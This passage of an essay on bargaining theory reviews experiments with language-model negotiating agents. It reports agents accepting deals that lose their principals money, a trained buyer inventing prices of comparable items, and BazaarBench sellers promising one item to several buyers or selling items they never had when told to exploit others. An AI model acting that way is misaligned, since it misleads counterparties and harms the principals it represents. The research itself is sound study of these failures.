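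Equal partners can always do this efficiently, whatever distribution their values are both drawn from, while a single owner and a buyer never can. A seller gains by overstating their value and a buyer by understating it. A half-owner with a middling value is equally likely to end up buying or selling, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating it, and the mechanism does not have to pay them to be honest.

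If both values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the shares are r and 1 − r, efficient dissolution is possible as long as

r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3

which allows the larger partner up to 79% of the firm. With a single owner the left side is 1, and the shortfall is again 1/6.

For equal partners, a simple auction is enough. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the firm and pays the other partner half of the winning bid. In the uniform case, each bids two thirds of their value. If the values are 0.9 and 0.4, the winner bids 0.6 and pays 0.3 for a half that is worth 0.45 to them and 0.2 to the other partner. This auction still works if one partner owns up to 57.7%. Beyond that, the larger partner will refuse, because the auction treats them as owning only half. A more elaborate version, which compensates the larger partner in advance, works up to the limit of 79%.

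Many partnership contracts use a different rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. In the uniform case with equal shares, a partner who values the firm at 0.8 does best by naming a price that values the whole firm at 0.65. If the other partner values it at 0.7, that partner buys, and the firm goes to the partner who values it less.

The timing of ownership matters for the same reason. The US Federal Communications Commission had proposed to allocate mobile telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues point out that before the draw, each applicant in effect owns an equal share of the licence, and the applicants would do better to join together and auction it among themselves. After the draw, one applicant owns the licence, and the impossibility theorem applies to any resale. According to the Coase theorem (a different idea from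 the Coase conjecture), parties who know everything about one another reach an efficient result whoever owns the asset. When values are hidden, who owns the asset first can determine whether an efficient sale takes place.

### What a refusal reveals

If a sale fails, the seller keeps the object, whatever the two sides have learned about each other. In other negotiations, the value of refusing an offer depends on how others interpret the refusal. For example, a litigant who turns down a settlement may appear to have a strong case, and the other side will then prepare differently for the trial.

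Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, study proposals that any party can publicly veto. After a veto, everyone returns to an existing game, such as a trial or a contest between rival technical standards. Earlier work by Celik and Peters showed that the best proposal may be one some parties refuse. One party's refusal can reveal information that makes the fallback worse for another party, who will then accept a worse deal.

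Balzer and Schneider get this benefit without the refusals, using what they call informational punishment. Before voting, each party gives private information to a device, such as a lawyer with sealed instructions. If anyone vetoes, the device publishes some of that information, possibly in blurred form; otherwise it publishes nothing.

They prove that if a proposal achieves an outcome when some parties refuse it, another proposal can achieve the same outcome with everyone taking part. The new mechanism reproduces the existing game in the cases where somebody would have refused. A device publishes information that tells anyone who vetoes the new mechanism what they would have learned from the others' refusals, so a veto is no more attractive than before. The proof requires that the mechanism can imitate the existing game and that nobody can commit to ignoring what the device publishes.

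Information can hurt the party who receives it. In one example, an incumbent firm knows which of two technologies customers want, and a new competitor does not. As long as the newcomer is unsure, it can expect some profit. Once it knows, it designs a product so close to the incumbent's that competition leaves it with no profit. If the incumbent has arranged to publish the answer after a veto, the newcomer will accept any proposal that doesn't lose it money.

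But the incumbent has to commit to this arrangement in advance. After a veto, it would rather keep the newcomer uncertain, because it earns more when the newcomer backs the wrong technology. If the incumbent can still change its mind then, its threat isn't credible and the newcomer will demand more.

Informational punishment does not help with the sale of a single object. A buyer who refuses gets zero whatever anyone publishes, so the threat of publication gives them no reason to accept. Informational punishment could help only if a refusal led to something whose outcome depends on beliefs, such as another round of haggling.

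### If software could prove its reports

The impossibility theorem assumes that each side has to reward the other for honesty. This reward might be unnecessary if both negotiators were programs that could prove they were reporting the reservation prices in their instructions. They could exchange these prices and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's was higher. In the uniform example, each side would gain 1/12 on average, neither would lose, and no outsider would have to pay.

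This would work only if the instructions contained the principal's true value. A principal who knew that the program would report honestly and trade at the midpoint could enter a false value. Both principals would then be playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game through their programs. A seller with a value of 0.4 would enter 0.52, and the average surplus would fall back to 9/64. The proof would therefore have to cover the principal's actual costs or revenue. Invoices or a signed resale contract might be enough for a company, but no document shows what a painting is worth to a collector.

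If such proof existed, it might not need to be compulsory. Suppose the rule treats a seller who proves nothing as having a value of 0 and a buyer who proves nothing as having a value of 1. Every other seller then gets a higher price by proving their value, and every other buyer gets a lower one. Balzer and Schneider use a similar argument for a device that could withhold its findings, where hiding information gains nothing if everyone assumes the worst about silence. But both sides would have to be bound to the midpoint price before proving anything, because a seller who saw the buyer's value and could still make a final offer would ask for a price equal to that value.

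Software might also make early consent easier, since a program can accept binding terms before it receives a reservation price. But the constraint concerns what the principal knows. If the principal already knows their value when they decide whether to use the program, withholding the number from it changes nothing. (A language model that accepts loss-making deals, as Bergemann and colleagues observed, also escapes the participation constraint, but at its principal's expense.)

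A program might help more directly with informational punishment. It could hold the incumbent's information and publish it automatically after a veto. The threat would be credible if the newcomer could inspect the code and the incumbent could neither change it nor switch it off. The newcomer would also need some assurance that the information was true, because an incumbent who could enter false information would use it to steer the newcomer towards the wrong technology.

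## Language models trained to bargain

The participation constraint protects a party only if that party recognises a bad deal and turns it down. Bargaining theory assumes that nobody accepts less than their fallback. A language model has the same right to refuse as a person, but it might accept a bad deal anyway, and training it to bargain can make it more or less likely to refuse.

### How often models accept a loss

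Bergemann and colleagues measured this in the tournament mentioned earlier. Because their market keeps binding offers apart from chat, a program can compare every accepted price with both sides' reservation prices. The tournament used five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Every buyer negotiated with every seller over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The buyer's reservation price was above the seller's for 400 products and below it for the other 200, where any agreement left at least one side worse off than no deal. Neither side was told which kind of product it faced.

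The prompt stated the agent's limit, forbade deals beyond it and told the agent to calculate its payoff before each decision. Under these instructions, the models rarely accepted a loss. The published rates imply 40 breaches of the limit in the 10,000 negotiations where both sides could gain and 63 in the 5,000 where no deal could benefit both.

Sellers committed 55 of those 63 breaches, and 50 of the 55 happened when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 over products that offered no gain, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither did so with any of the other four buyers. A company that tested GPT-4.1 as a seller only against these milder buyers would have concluded that it always respects its limit.

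The task was also easy in that an agent only had to compare two prices. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, where a buyer had to work out its expected profit, the weakest models accepted losses far more often. Models seem to keep to the participation constraint when the comparison is simple and the other side does not push hard.

### Asking for more and still closing the deal

When both sides could gain from a deal, o3 captured the largest share of the surplus (47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller) and reached agreement most often (98% and 96%). As a seller, it opened at three times its reservation price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than they did. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got only 24% of the surplus and closed 86% of the deals, the lowest rate in the tournament.

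In Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, a side that asks for more loses sales, because the two prices either cross or the talks end. With ten rounds, a seller can open with an extreme price and withdraw it later. Taken together, the five models closed about 94% of the deals that could have benefited both sides. (Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that even perfectly rational traders would have to miss some.)

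Sellers got more than half the surplus in nearly every pairing. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the protocol, in which the seller always names the first price. The price information given to the agents may also have contributed. Both agents could look up a product's highest and lowest past price, and the seller's limit was always 10 to 40% below the lowest, so any price within that range gave the seller a profit. The buyer never opened in the tournament, so its results cannot separate the two explanations. In Liang and Xu's experiment, it hardly mattered who made the first offer.

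### Imitation followed by reward

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played both sides. Next, they trained by reinforcement learning, negotiating against GPT-4.1. Each Qwen3 model played each negotiation eight times, a program scored the results, and the training made the moves from the better-scoring attempts more likely.

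The table shows how the models did against GPT-4.1 on products where both sides could gain. The share of surplus counts only the deals they reached.

| Model and role | Deals, untrained | Deals, after imitation | Deals, after reward | Share, untrained | Share, after imitation | Share, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, seller | 97% | 49% | 99% | 39% | 58% | 40% |
| 14B, buyer | 97% | 72% | 96% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
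| 8B, seller | 80% | 70% | 78% | 33% | 61% | 32% |
| 8B, buyer | 70% | 86% | 70% | 22% | 41% | 20% |

After imitation training, the models held out for better terms and, except for the 8B buyer, closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes and left most figures within two points of their starting values. The pattern was much the same against o3-mini, which the models had not bargained with in training.

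A principal cares about both columns, and multiplying them gives the average share over all negotiations, including those that failed. By this measure, imitation helped three of the four agents, raising the 8B seller, for example, from 26% to 43%. But the 14B seller fell from 38% to 29% because half its negotiations now ended without a deal. Reinforcement learning raised that seller to 40% and left the other three slightly worse off than before any training.

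Bergemann and colleagues attribute the second stage's effect to the reward. An agent could earn up to 1.5 points for issuing valid commands and making consistent offers, and up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. It earned no surplus points if it walked away or accepted a loss. If a seller's reservation price is 100 and the buyer's final offer is 80, refusing saves the seller's principal 20, but the agent's reward is the same whether it refuses or accepts. They argue that the training pushed the agents towards accepting because some deals earned surplus points and walking away never did.

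The 8B seller's behaviour fits this account. On products that offered no gain, it accepted a loss against o3-mini in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%, so larger models may be less sensitive to the flaw, but two models are too few to tell.

The explanation fits the lost surplus less well. Every agent's share fell, although the reward increased with an agent's share. The 8B buyer also closed fewer deals than it had after imitation, so it lost points for both its share and its deals. Perhaps the points for valid commands and consistent offers, which made up more than half of the maximum score, influenced the training more than the terms of the deal did. Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for deals beyond an agent's limit but did not test one.

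### A reward that makes refusal better than a loss

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with a reward that does include a penalty. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price p, the buyer earns

(B − p) / |B − C|

and if they don't agree, it earns 0. With a budget of 50 and a cost of 30, a price of 40 earns 0.5. If the cost is 60, the best price the seller can accept earns the buyer −1, so it does better to walk away. Any offer above the budget also ends the negotiation with a reward of −1, even if the seller has not accepted it.

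The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and an untrained copy of the same model played the seller. Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products after it had completed about 30,000 practice negotiations.

| Buyer | Deals reached | Share of surplus per deal | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73% | 24% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92% | 84% | 0.10% |
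| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, no special training | 92% | 44% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated offers above the budget within the first few updates. GPT-5.4 made no such offers without such training, so newer frontier models may not need it to stay within a limit this simple.

The buyer took longer to learn how to get better terms. It first learned that lower opening offers brought lower prices, but it soon opened so low that sellers walked away. After about 20 updates, it began to open a little higher and concede more, and more deals closed again. From about the thirtieth update, it lowered its opening offers again, but now it kept sellers negotiating and still closed about 90% of deals. In one example, a bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. The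 trained model offered $10, $25 and then $30, which it called its best offer, and bought the bottle for $30.

This does not prove that a penalty would have kept Bergemann and colleagues' sellers within their limits. The buyers in that study hardly ever broke their limits even without a penalty, and the two studies also differ in the model, the opponent and the use of imitation. Liu and colleagues' sellers could not break their limits, because a program blocked any response below cost. This kept the buyer from learning to exploit a seller's mistakes, but it also means nobody knows whether the trained buyer would push weak sellers into losses as o3 did.

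The trained buyer kept some of its advantage when the seller was GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. It reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, but Liu and colleagues inconsistently report 0.408 as both its average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the failed negotiations should lower the average reward to about 0.31. That is still well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. Skill at persuasion helped little against a seller instructed to refuse almost everything, which held the trained buyer to 13% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 to 2%.

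### Turning down a meeting

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SocialRL, a training method from Microsoft, and applies it to a model with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained separate copies of the model in six settings. In two (Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo), the parties divide a stock of goods that each values differently. In another two (Craigslist and Marketplace), they haggle over a price. In the fifth they negotiate a job contract with five terms, and in the sixth, the time of a meeting.

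In the meeting task, the agent and the person who asked for the meeting have opposite preferences among the times when both are free. The agent earns 1 for booking the time its principal likes best, and 0 for booking the time its principal likes least or booking nothing. Before this training, the agent agreed to almost any time the other side proposed.

| Result | Before calendar training | After calendar training |
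|---|---|---|
| Meeting booked | 92% | 74% |
| Principal's best time | 16% | 38% |
| Reward of zero | 63% | 35% |

A negotiation without a meeting also earns zero. The figures therefore imply that meetings at the worst possible time fell from 55% of negotiations to 9%, while negotiations that produced no meeting rose from 8% to 26%. (The "before" column describes a copy that had already trained in Marketplace. That copy scored 0.27 at scheduling and the untrained model 0.30, so the gain over the untrained model may be slightly smaller.)

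Whether the principal is better off depends on what happens to them if no meeting is booked. The reward is the same for no meeting as for a meeting at the worst time. Someone who must speak to a client this week would probably prefer the worst time to no meeting, and for them the drop in meetings booked, from 92% to 74% of negotiations, is a loss. A designer who sets the reward for failing to agree is assuming how much that failure hurts the principal.

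This reward has the same flaw as the one Bergemann and colleagues used, since a refusal and the worst acceptance both earn zero. But here the agent learned to refuse more, possibly because rejecting an offer does not end the talks. An agent that rejects a poor offer early may still get a better one, and the reward for the final deal then reinforces the rejection. In Deal or No Deal, the untrained model rejected offers in at most 3% of its moves and the trained one in about 14%. Yet the trained model failed to agree in only 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a copy that had only imitated examples. Both the calendar task and Marketplace guaranteed that some mutually acceptable agreement existed. Where none exists, no better offer can follow, and the agent has no reason to prefer walking away to accepting a loss, because both earn zero.

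In the price settings, the small model also had to learn to hide its limit and open with a lower offer. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget, and its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. After training, it almost never revealed the limit and opened at 36%. In Craigslist, the trained buyer also began to cite the prices of comparable items, although it had no information about any. Hua and colleagues count this invented evidence as a limitation. A principal might have to answer for such claims, and a reward based only on the final price gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

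### What carries over to another game

Hua and colleagues tested each trained copy in all six settings. The scores run from 0 to 1 but measure different things in different settings, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Tested in | Untrained | Trained in the same setting | Best copy trained elsewhere | Worst copy trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 (job contract) | 0.56 (Marketplace) |
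| CaSiNo | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 (job contract) | 0.46 (Marketplace) |
| Craigslist | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.50 (Marketplace) | 0.17 (calendar) |
| Job contract | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 (Deal or No Deal) | 0.31 (calendar) |
| Calendar | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.37 (job contract) | 0.27 (Craigslist) |
| Marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.49 (Craigslist) | 0.15 (Deal or No Deal) |

Training on either of the two price games improved performance in the other, and no other pair showed nearly as much transfer. The games have different interfaces, opponents and definitions of the price range, but in both a buyer gains by opening low, hiding its limit and conceding slowly. Training on the job contract brought small gains in several other settings, perhaps because it involves conceding unimportant terms in exchange for important ones.

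Training a model in one setting can also make it worse in another. The copy trained on the calendar scored about half as much in Craigslist as the untrained model. When Hua and colleagues trained a single copy in all six settings one after another, the order affected its average score, which was 0.63 with the calendar first and 0.56 in an order designed to be bad, with the calendar last. A company that retrains its purchasing agent to book meetings should therefore test its purchasing again.

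Predicting the other side's answer is one skill that might carry over, and working backwards from a veto requires it. In a separate experiment in four of the settings, Hua and colleagues trained copies of a model to imitate transcripts from GPT-5.2, which included its guess about the other side's preferences and its prediction of the next move. These copies scored 0.55 on average, while copies that learned only from the moves scored 0.50 and the untrained model scored 0.45. Across the trained copies, those that predicted moves more accurately tended to score higher, but accuracy about preferences made little difference. A proposer who knows what the responder wants still has to judge which offers the responder will refuse. Telling the untrained model to write out the same steps lowered its score to 0.35.

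### New rules and trained opponents

None of the three studies changed who may propose or who makes the last offer while keeping the payoffs the same. Bergemann et al. and Liu et al. tested their agents against new opponents under the rules used in training. The six settings in Hua et al. have different rules, but they also differ in what the parties negotiate over and how they value it, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the rules.

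Liu and colleagues' buyer opened at $10 for a cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. This did no harm because the buyer had up to six turns to make offers. If the buyer had only one offer, as in the ultimatum game, the same opening would lose the sale. A rational buyer would offer more under that rule, but an agent trained to open low might not.

The studies also don't report results for two trained agents bargaining with each other. Bergemann and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 fixed as the opponent because the payoff from each move changes when the opponent is also learning, and two agents that adapt to each other can settle into poor strategies. Liu and colleagues trained only the buyer to study its behaviour in isolation.

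Much of what a trained agent gains comes at its opponent's expense. In Liu and colleagues' test, training raised the buyer's average share of the possible surplus from 18% to 77%, with every product weighted equally. About 19 points of this gain came from extra deals and about 41 came from the seller. A seller's principal who saw these figures would want to train an agent too, and the buyer would then be unlikely to keep all 41 points.

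Two such agents might clash if they bargained with each other. After imitation training, the 14B buyer took 45% of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1, and the 14B seller took 58% in its own deals with GPT-4.1. They could not both get this much from each other, because the shares add up to 103%. Tough bargainers can still reach agreement. When o3 negotiated with a copy of itself, the two closed 99% of the deals that could benefit both, and the seller got 68% of the surplus. But as a seller, o3 opened with a high price and then conceded quickly, whereas the 14B seller failed to agree with GPT-4.1 half the time. It would probably fail more often against a buyer that held out as long as it did.

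## Markets where AI agents buy and sell

The agents in the training studies bargained with one opponent at a time. In a market, a buyer's agent can ask several sellers for offers. If the first offer is poor, a second gives the agent an outside option, but this helps only if the agent waits for it.

### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study AI agents that buy and sell. Some agents represent customers who want a meal or a contractor, and others represent the businesses. Only the customers' agents can search for the other side. Both kinds of agent can exchange messages, but only a business's agent can make a formal offer, which lists items and prices. A customer's agent accepts an offer by paying for it, and no person approves the payment.

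An order is worth twice the average price of the requested items to the customer if it includes all of them and the business has every amenity the customer asked for. Otherwise it is worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for a suitable meal gains $22, but one who pays $18 for the same meal at a restaurant without the requested parking loses $18.

Every model favoured the first proposal it received, which Bansal and colleagues call first-proposal bias. In some settings, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias when hiring a contractor, taking the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This ratio of 4.5 is well below the 10 to 30 in the paper's abstract. But the two rates would fit 9 and 2 choices out of only 15, so the exact ratio may not mean much.

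Bansal and colleagues say little about how they varied the order in which offers arrived. They describe a related test more fully, in which they rearranged three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose each position about equally often, although the order in which offers arrived did affect these models.

An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but it can't know they are equally good until it has seen them all. A bias toward first offers probably does more harm when the early offers are bad. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses and accepted their early proposals, but they did not test this explanation separately.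 When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result.

### Competing on speed instead of price

Suppose three restaurants can each make a meal for $8, and a customer's agent will pay up to $20. If the agent compares all three offers, a restaurant that asks $15 loses to one that asks $14, and competition pushes the price towards $8. If the agent accepts the first offer of $20 or less, the fastest restaurant can ask for nearly $20, like the proposer in an ultimatum game. A slower restaurant gains nothing by asking $9, so it would do better to buy faster software, because being first is worth up to $12 a meal.

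This is a prediction about what sellers would do once they noticed the bias. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier sales, so the experiment could not test whether prices would rise or sellers would race one another.

Traders on stock exchanges already race to get their orders in first. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this race on exchanges processing orders one at a time. They propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction. Budish (2016) explains in a set of slides that somebody always wins a race, even if only by a nanosecond, but traders whose orders count as simultaneous have to compete on price.

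A marketplace for AI agents could likewise hold all proposals until a deadline and show them together. A minute's delay would matter little for a dinner reservation and more for a taxi. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with language models as buyers, or a rerun of the arrival-order test with models released in 2026. (Centralised matching, which the next section covers, also collects everyone's choices before it makes any match final.)

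Most models can compare offers when they see them all at once and don't have to wait for them. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels shown side by side, with each set presented in two orders. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features, although one of them still picked the first-listed hotel 81% of the time.

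But the order of offers on the page can then affect which one an agent chooses. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed models eight products in two rows of four. Their estimates imply that if all eight were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference, and they still favoured some positions when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a similar effect when models chose between software tools with identical descriptions, and recommends listing tools in random order. A market that holds offers until a deadline should probably list them in random order too.

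Training may also make agents more patient. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent trained to delay agreement while it compares several buyers.

### Project Deal

Speed gave no advantage in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with real belongings that the company ran in December 2025 and published the following April. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco each received $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. An agent for each person then traded in a channel on the messaging platform Slack. A program looped through the agents at random, so chance decided who could propose next, as in Baron and Ferejohn's committee. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

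The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods. The participants had no say once trading began. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody exchanged anything. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned of this difference only after completing a survey.

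The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Result | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
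| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model improved the price by 12 to 13%. These estimates compare sales of the same item in different versions of the market. For example, a folding bike in need of repair sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. The estimates may be too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising partners.

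Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen. In this market, a participant with the weaker model could not make up for that disadvantage by telling the agent to be tougher.

Participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred what Opus got them, and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, this result is compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a clear preference for Opus, so it does not show that people can't tell the difference.

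The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded cheap goods with colleagues, using money they had been given. Both models were Anthropic's own. In a market between strangers, or between a customer and a firm, agents would face more pressure and more attempts to deceive them. The price gap between strong and weak models could also be larger or smaller there.

### What a principal's approval protects

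One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. He would presumably have stopped the purchase if his agent had asked. With ratification, the agent negotiates the terms, but the deal becomes binding only when its principal approves it, so the principal holds a veto.

Approval would probably not have helped the owner of the folding bike. A price of $38 may look fair to someone who doesn't know that another agent could get $65. A principal can easily compare a deal with no deal, so approval protects the participation constraint. It does much less to protect the principal's share of the surplus, which depends on offers the principal never sees. For the same reason, it does not correct first-proposal bias if the agent submits only the first proposal. To correct that bias, the principal would need to see all the offers that arrived before a deadline.

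Agents can also make promises that conflict with one another. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which accepting an offer does not reserve the item. All five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer under ordinary instructions. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more conflicting promises. A seller who had to approve each deal might notice that the item was already promised, but a platform could prevent the conflict without requiring anyone's approval by reserving the item after the first acceptance.

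Requiring a principal to ratify its agent's deals doesn't protect the other side, because a principal who tells an agent to exploit other traders would approve the results. When Wang and colleagues gave agents that instruction, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from sales of items the sellers never had.

### What approval costs

Requiring both principals to approve every deal in Project Deal would have meant 372 approvals, or between five and six per participant. That is manageable for a week of trading second-hand goods, but a purchasing agent that places orders all day would need far more, and a busy principal might start approving them without reading them. A company could limit the work by reviewing only deals above a certain price and letting a program check the rest against the agent's limits.

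Approval also takes time, during which the other side doesn't know whether it has a deal. Suppose a seller's agent accepts $50 for a bike, subject to the seller's approval within a day. If somebody offers $60 in the meantime, the seller can reject the first deal and take the second. The first buyer can't safely buy another bike while waiting, so they may offer less. A late veto also makes lying less risky, as in Compte and Jehiel's model.

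### How a veto at home can help a negotiator

Needing approval can also get a negotiator better terms. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator may gain from being unable to concede. In the earlier example, the buyer would pay up to 120 and the seller would accept as little as 90, so if they settle halfway, the price is 105. If the buyer's agent needs the consent of a purchasing board that rejects any price above 100, the price must fall between 90 and 100. Settling halfway then gives a price of 95, which saves the buyer 10.

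The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in 1988 for governments that need approval at home for the treaties they negotiate abroad. He called the agreements that would win approval the win-set. A small win-set can help a negotiator get better terms, but it also makes failure more likely. If the seller in the example would take no less than 105, the board's limit prevents a deal that would create a surplus of 15.

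The limit works only if the other side believes it. A principal who would pay 120 gains by approving a price of 105, so a threat to reject that price isn't credible. The board's limit is credible if its members have a fixed budget or value the purchase less than the buyer does. A single person who uses an AI agent usually has no such board, and requiring the agent to get that person's approval adds little bargaining power by itself.

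A buyer's agent can also falsely claim that its principal will reject any price above 100. A seller's agent has little reason to believe this unless it can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments that agents initiate, uses cryptographically signed "mandates", according to Bansal and colleagues. If a mandate contained a price cap that the seller could read, a cap of 100 might make the limit credible, as long as the principal couldn't quickly issue another mandate. A cap of 120 would instead reveal the buyer's reservation price.

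### Advice compared with delegation

When the principal keeps the final decision, the principal and others can also miss good deals. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, and the other two privately accepted or declined it. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

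Each game offered a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. An "advisor" suggested a move that the player could use, change or ignore. A "coach" commented on the player's idea. A "delegate" made the move for the player. Players could decline the help on any turn.

More people preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The model's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own in all three games. Players with the advisor or the coach often changed or ignored these proposals and went back to the kinds of trades that people make without help. When some players used the delegate, the others also benefited, gaining 21.6% because they received better offers. The evidence that people gained individually by delegating was weaker.

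The experiment does not test ratification directly, because players could rewrite the advisor's proposals, while a principal with a veto can only approve or reject them. The researchers also gave every chip an exact value, so the model could not make a mistake like the duplicate snowboard. Delegation should look better in such a game than in a market where the agent knows its principal only from a short interview. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the principal a limited time to veto the agent's decision, but they did not test this.

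### What communication standards guarantee

Agents from different companies need a common format for their messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange messages. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that neither standard ensures that a negotiation is efficient or that agents benefit from being honest.

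In August 2026, they reported testing whether such guarantees hold when language models follow a mechanism's rules. They wrote the rules as message formats that A2A could carry, and a program checked each message before delivering it. One mechanism was a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding honestly is each bidder's best choice. In the basic version, three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90.

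| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| The agent with the highest value won | 30 of 30 trials | 30 of 30 trials |
| Its bid equalled its true value | 1 of 30 trials | 30 of 30 trials |
| Range of its bids | 75 to 100 | 90 every time |

The smaller model's inexact bids did no harm because they were always above 65, the second-highest value. If that value had been 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the item to an agent that valued it less. A bid of 100 against a rival's 95 would have won the item at a loss of 5. A company that recorded only who won would see no difference between the two models.

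The same study shows that checking messages does not make a deal efficient. In its bargaining task, two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other good. Total value is highest when each agent gets all of the good it prefers, and splitting both goods equally achieves 75% of that maximum. With a fixed format and checked messages, the two models achieved only 78% and 83% of the maximum. The checking program could reject invalid offers but could not find better trades for the agents.

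Results from two Llama models in a researchers' test program are weak evidence about the agents that companies now use, and Albayaydh and Zhao never had the two models negotiate with each other. Still, the auction result shows that an agent may not bid honestly even when honesty is its best choice.

Their bargaining format has messages for making an offer, accepting one and leaving, but none for accepting subject to the principal's approval. A2A has a status for tasks that need further input, which developers could probably use for this. Otherwise an agent has to explain in ordinary text that its principal must still approve the deal, and the other side's software may treat the deal as closed.

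## Matching markets where one side makes the offers

An agent that accepts the first suitable offer loses any better one that arrives later, unless its acceptance is provisional. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, Gale and Shapley (1962) studied a procedure that uses provisional acceptance. It suits markets in which each party wants a partner and the two sides don't negotiate a price, such as those that match students with colleges or new doctors with hospitals.

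### Holding an offer without accepting it

The procedure, called deferred acceptance, works as follows when workers propose and each firm has one job:

1. Every worker applies to the firm at the top of their list.
2. Each firm puts its favourite applicant on hold and rejects the others, along with anyone it would rather not hire at all.
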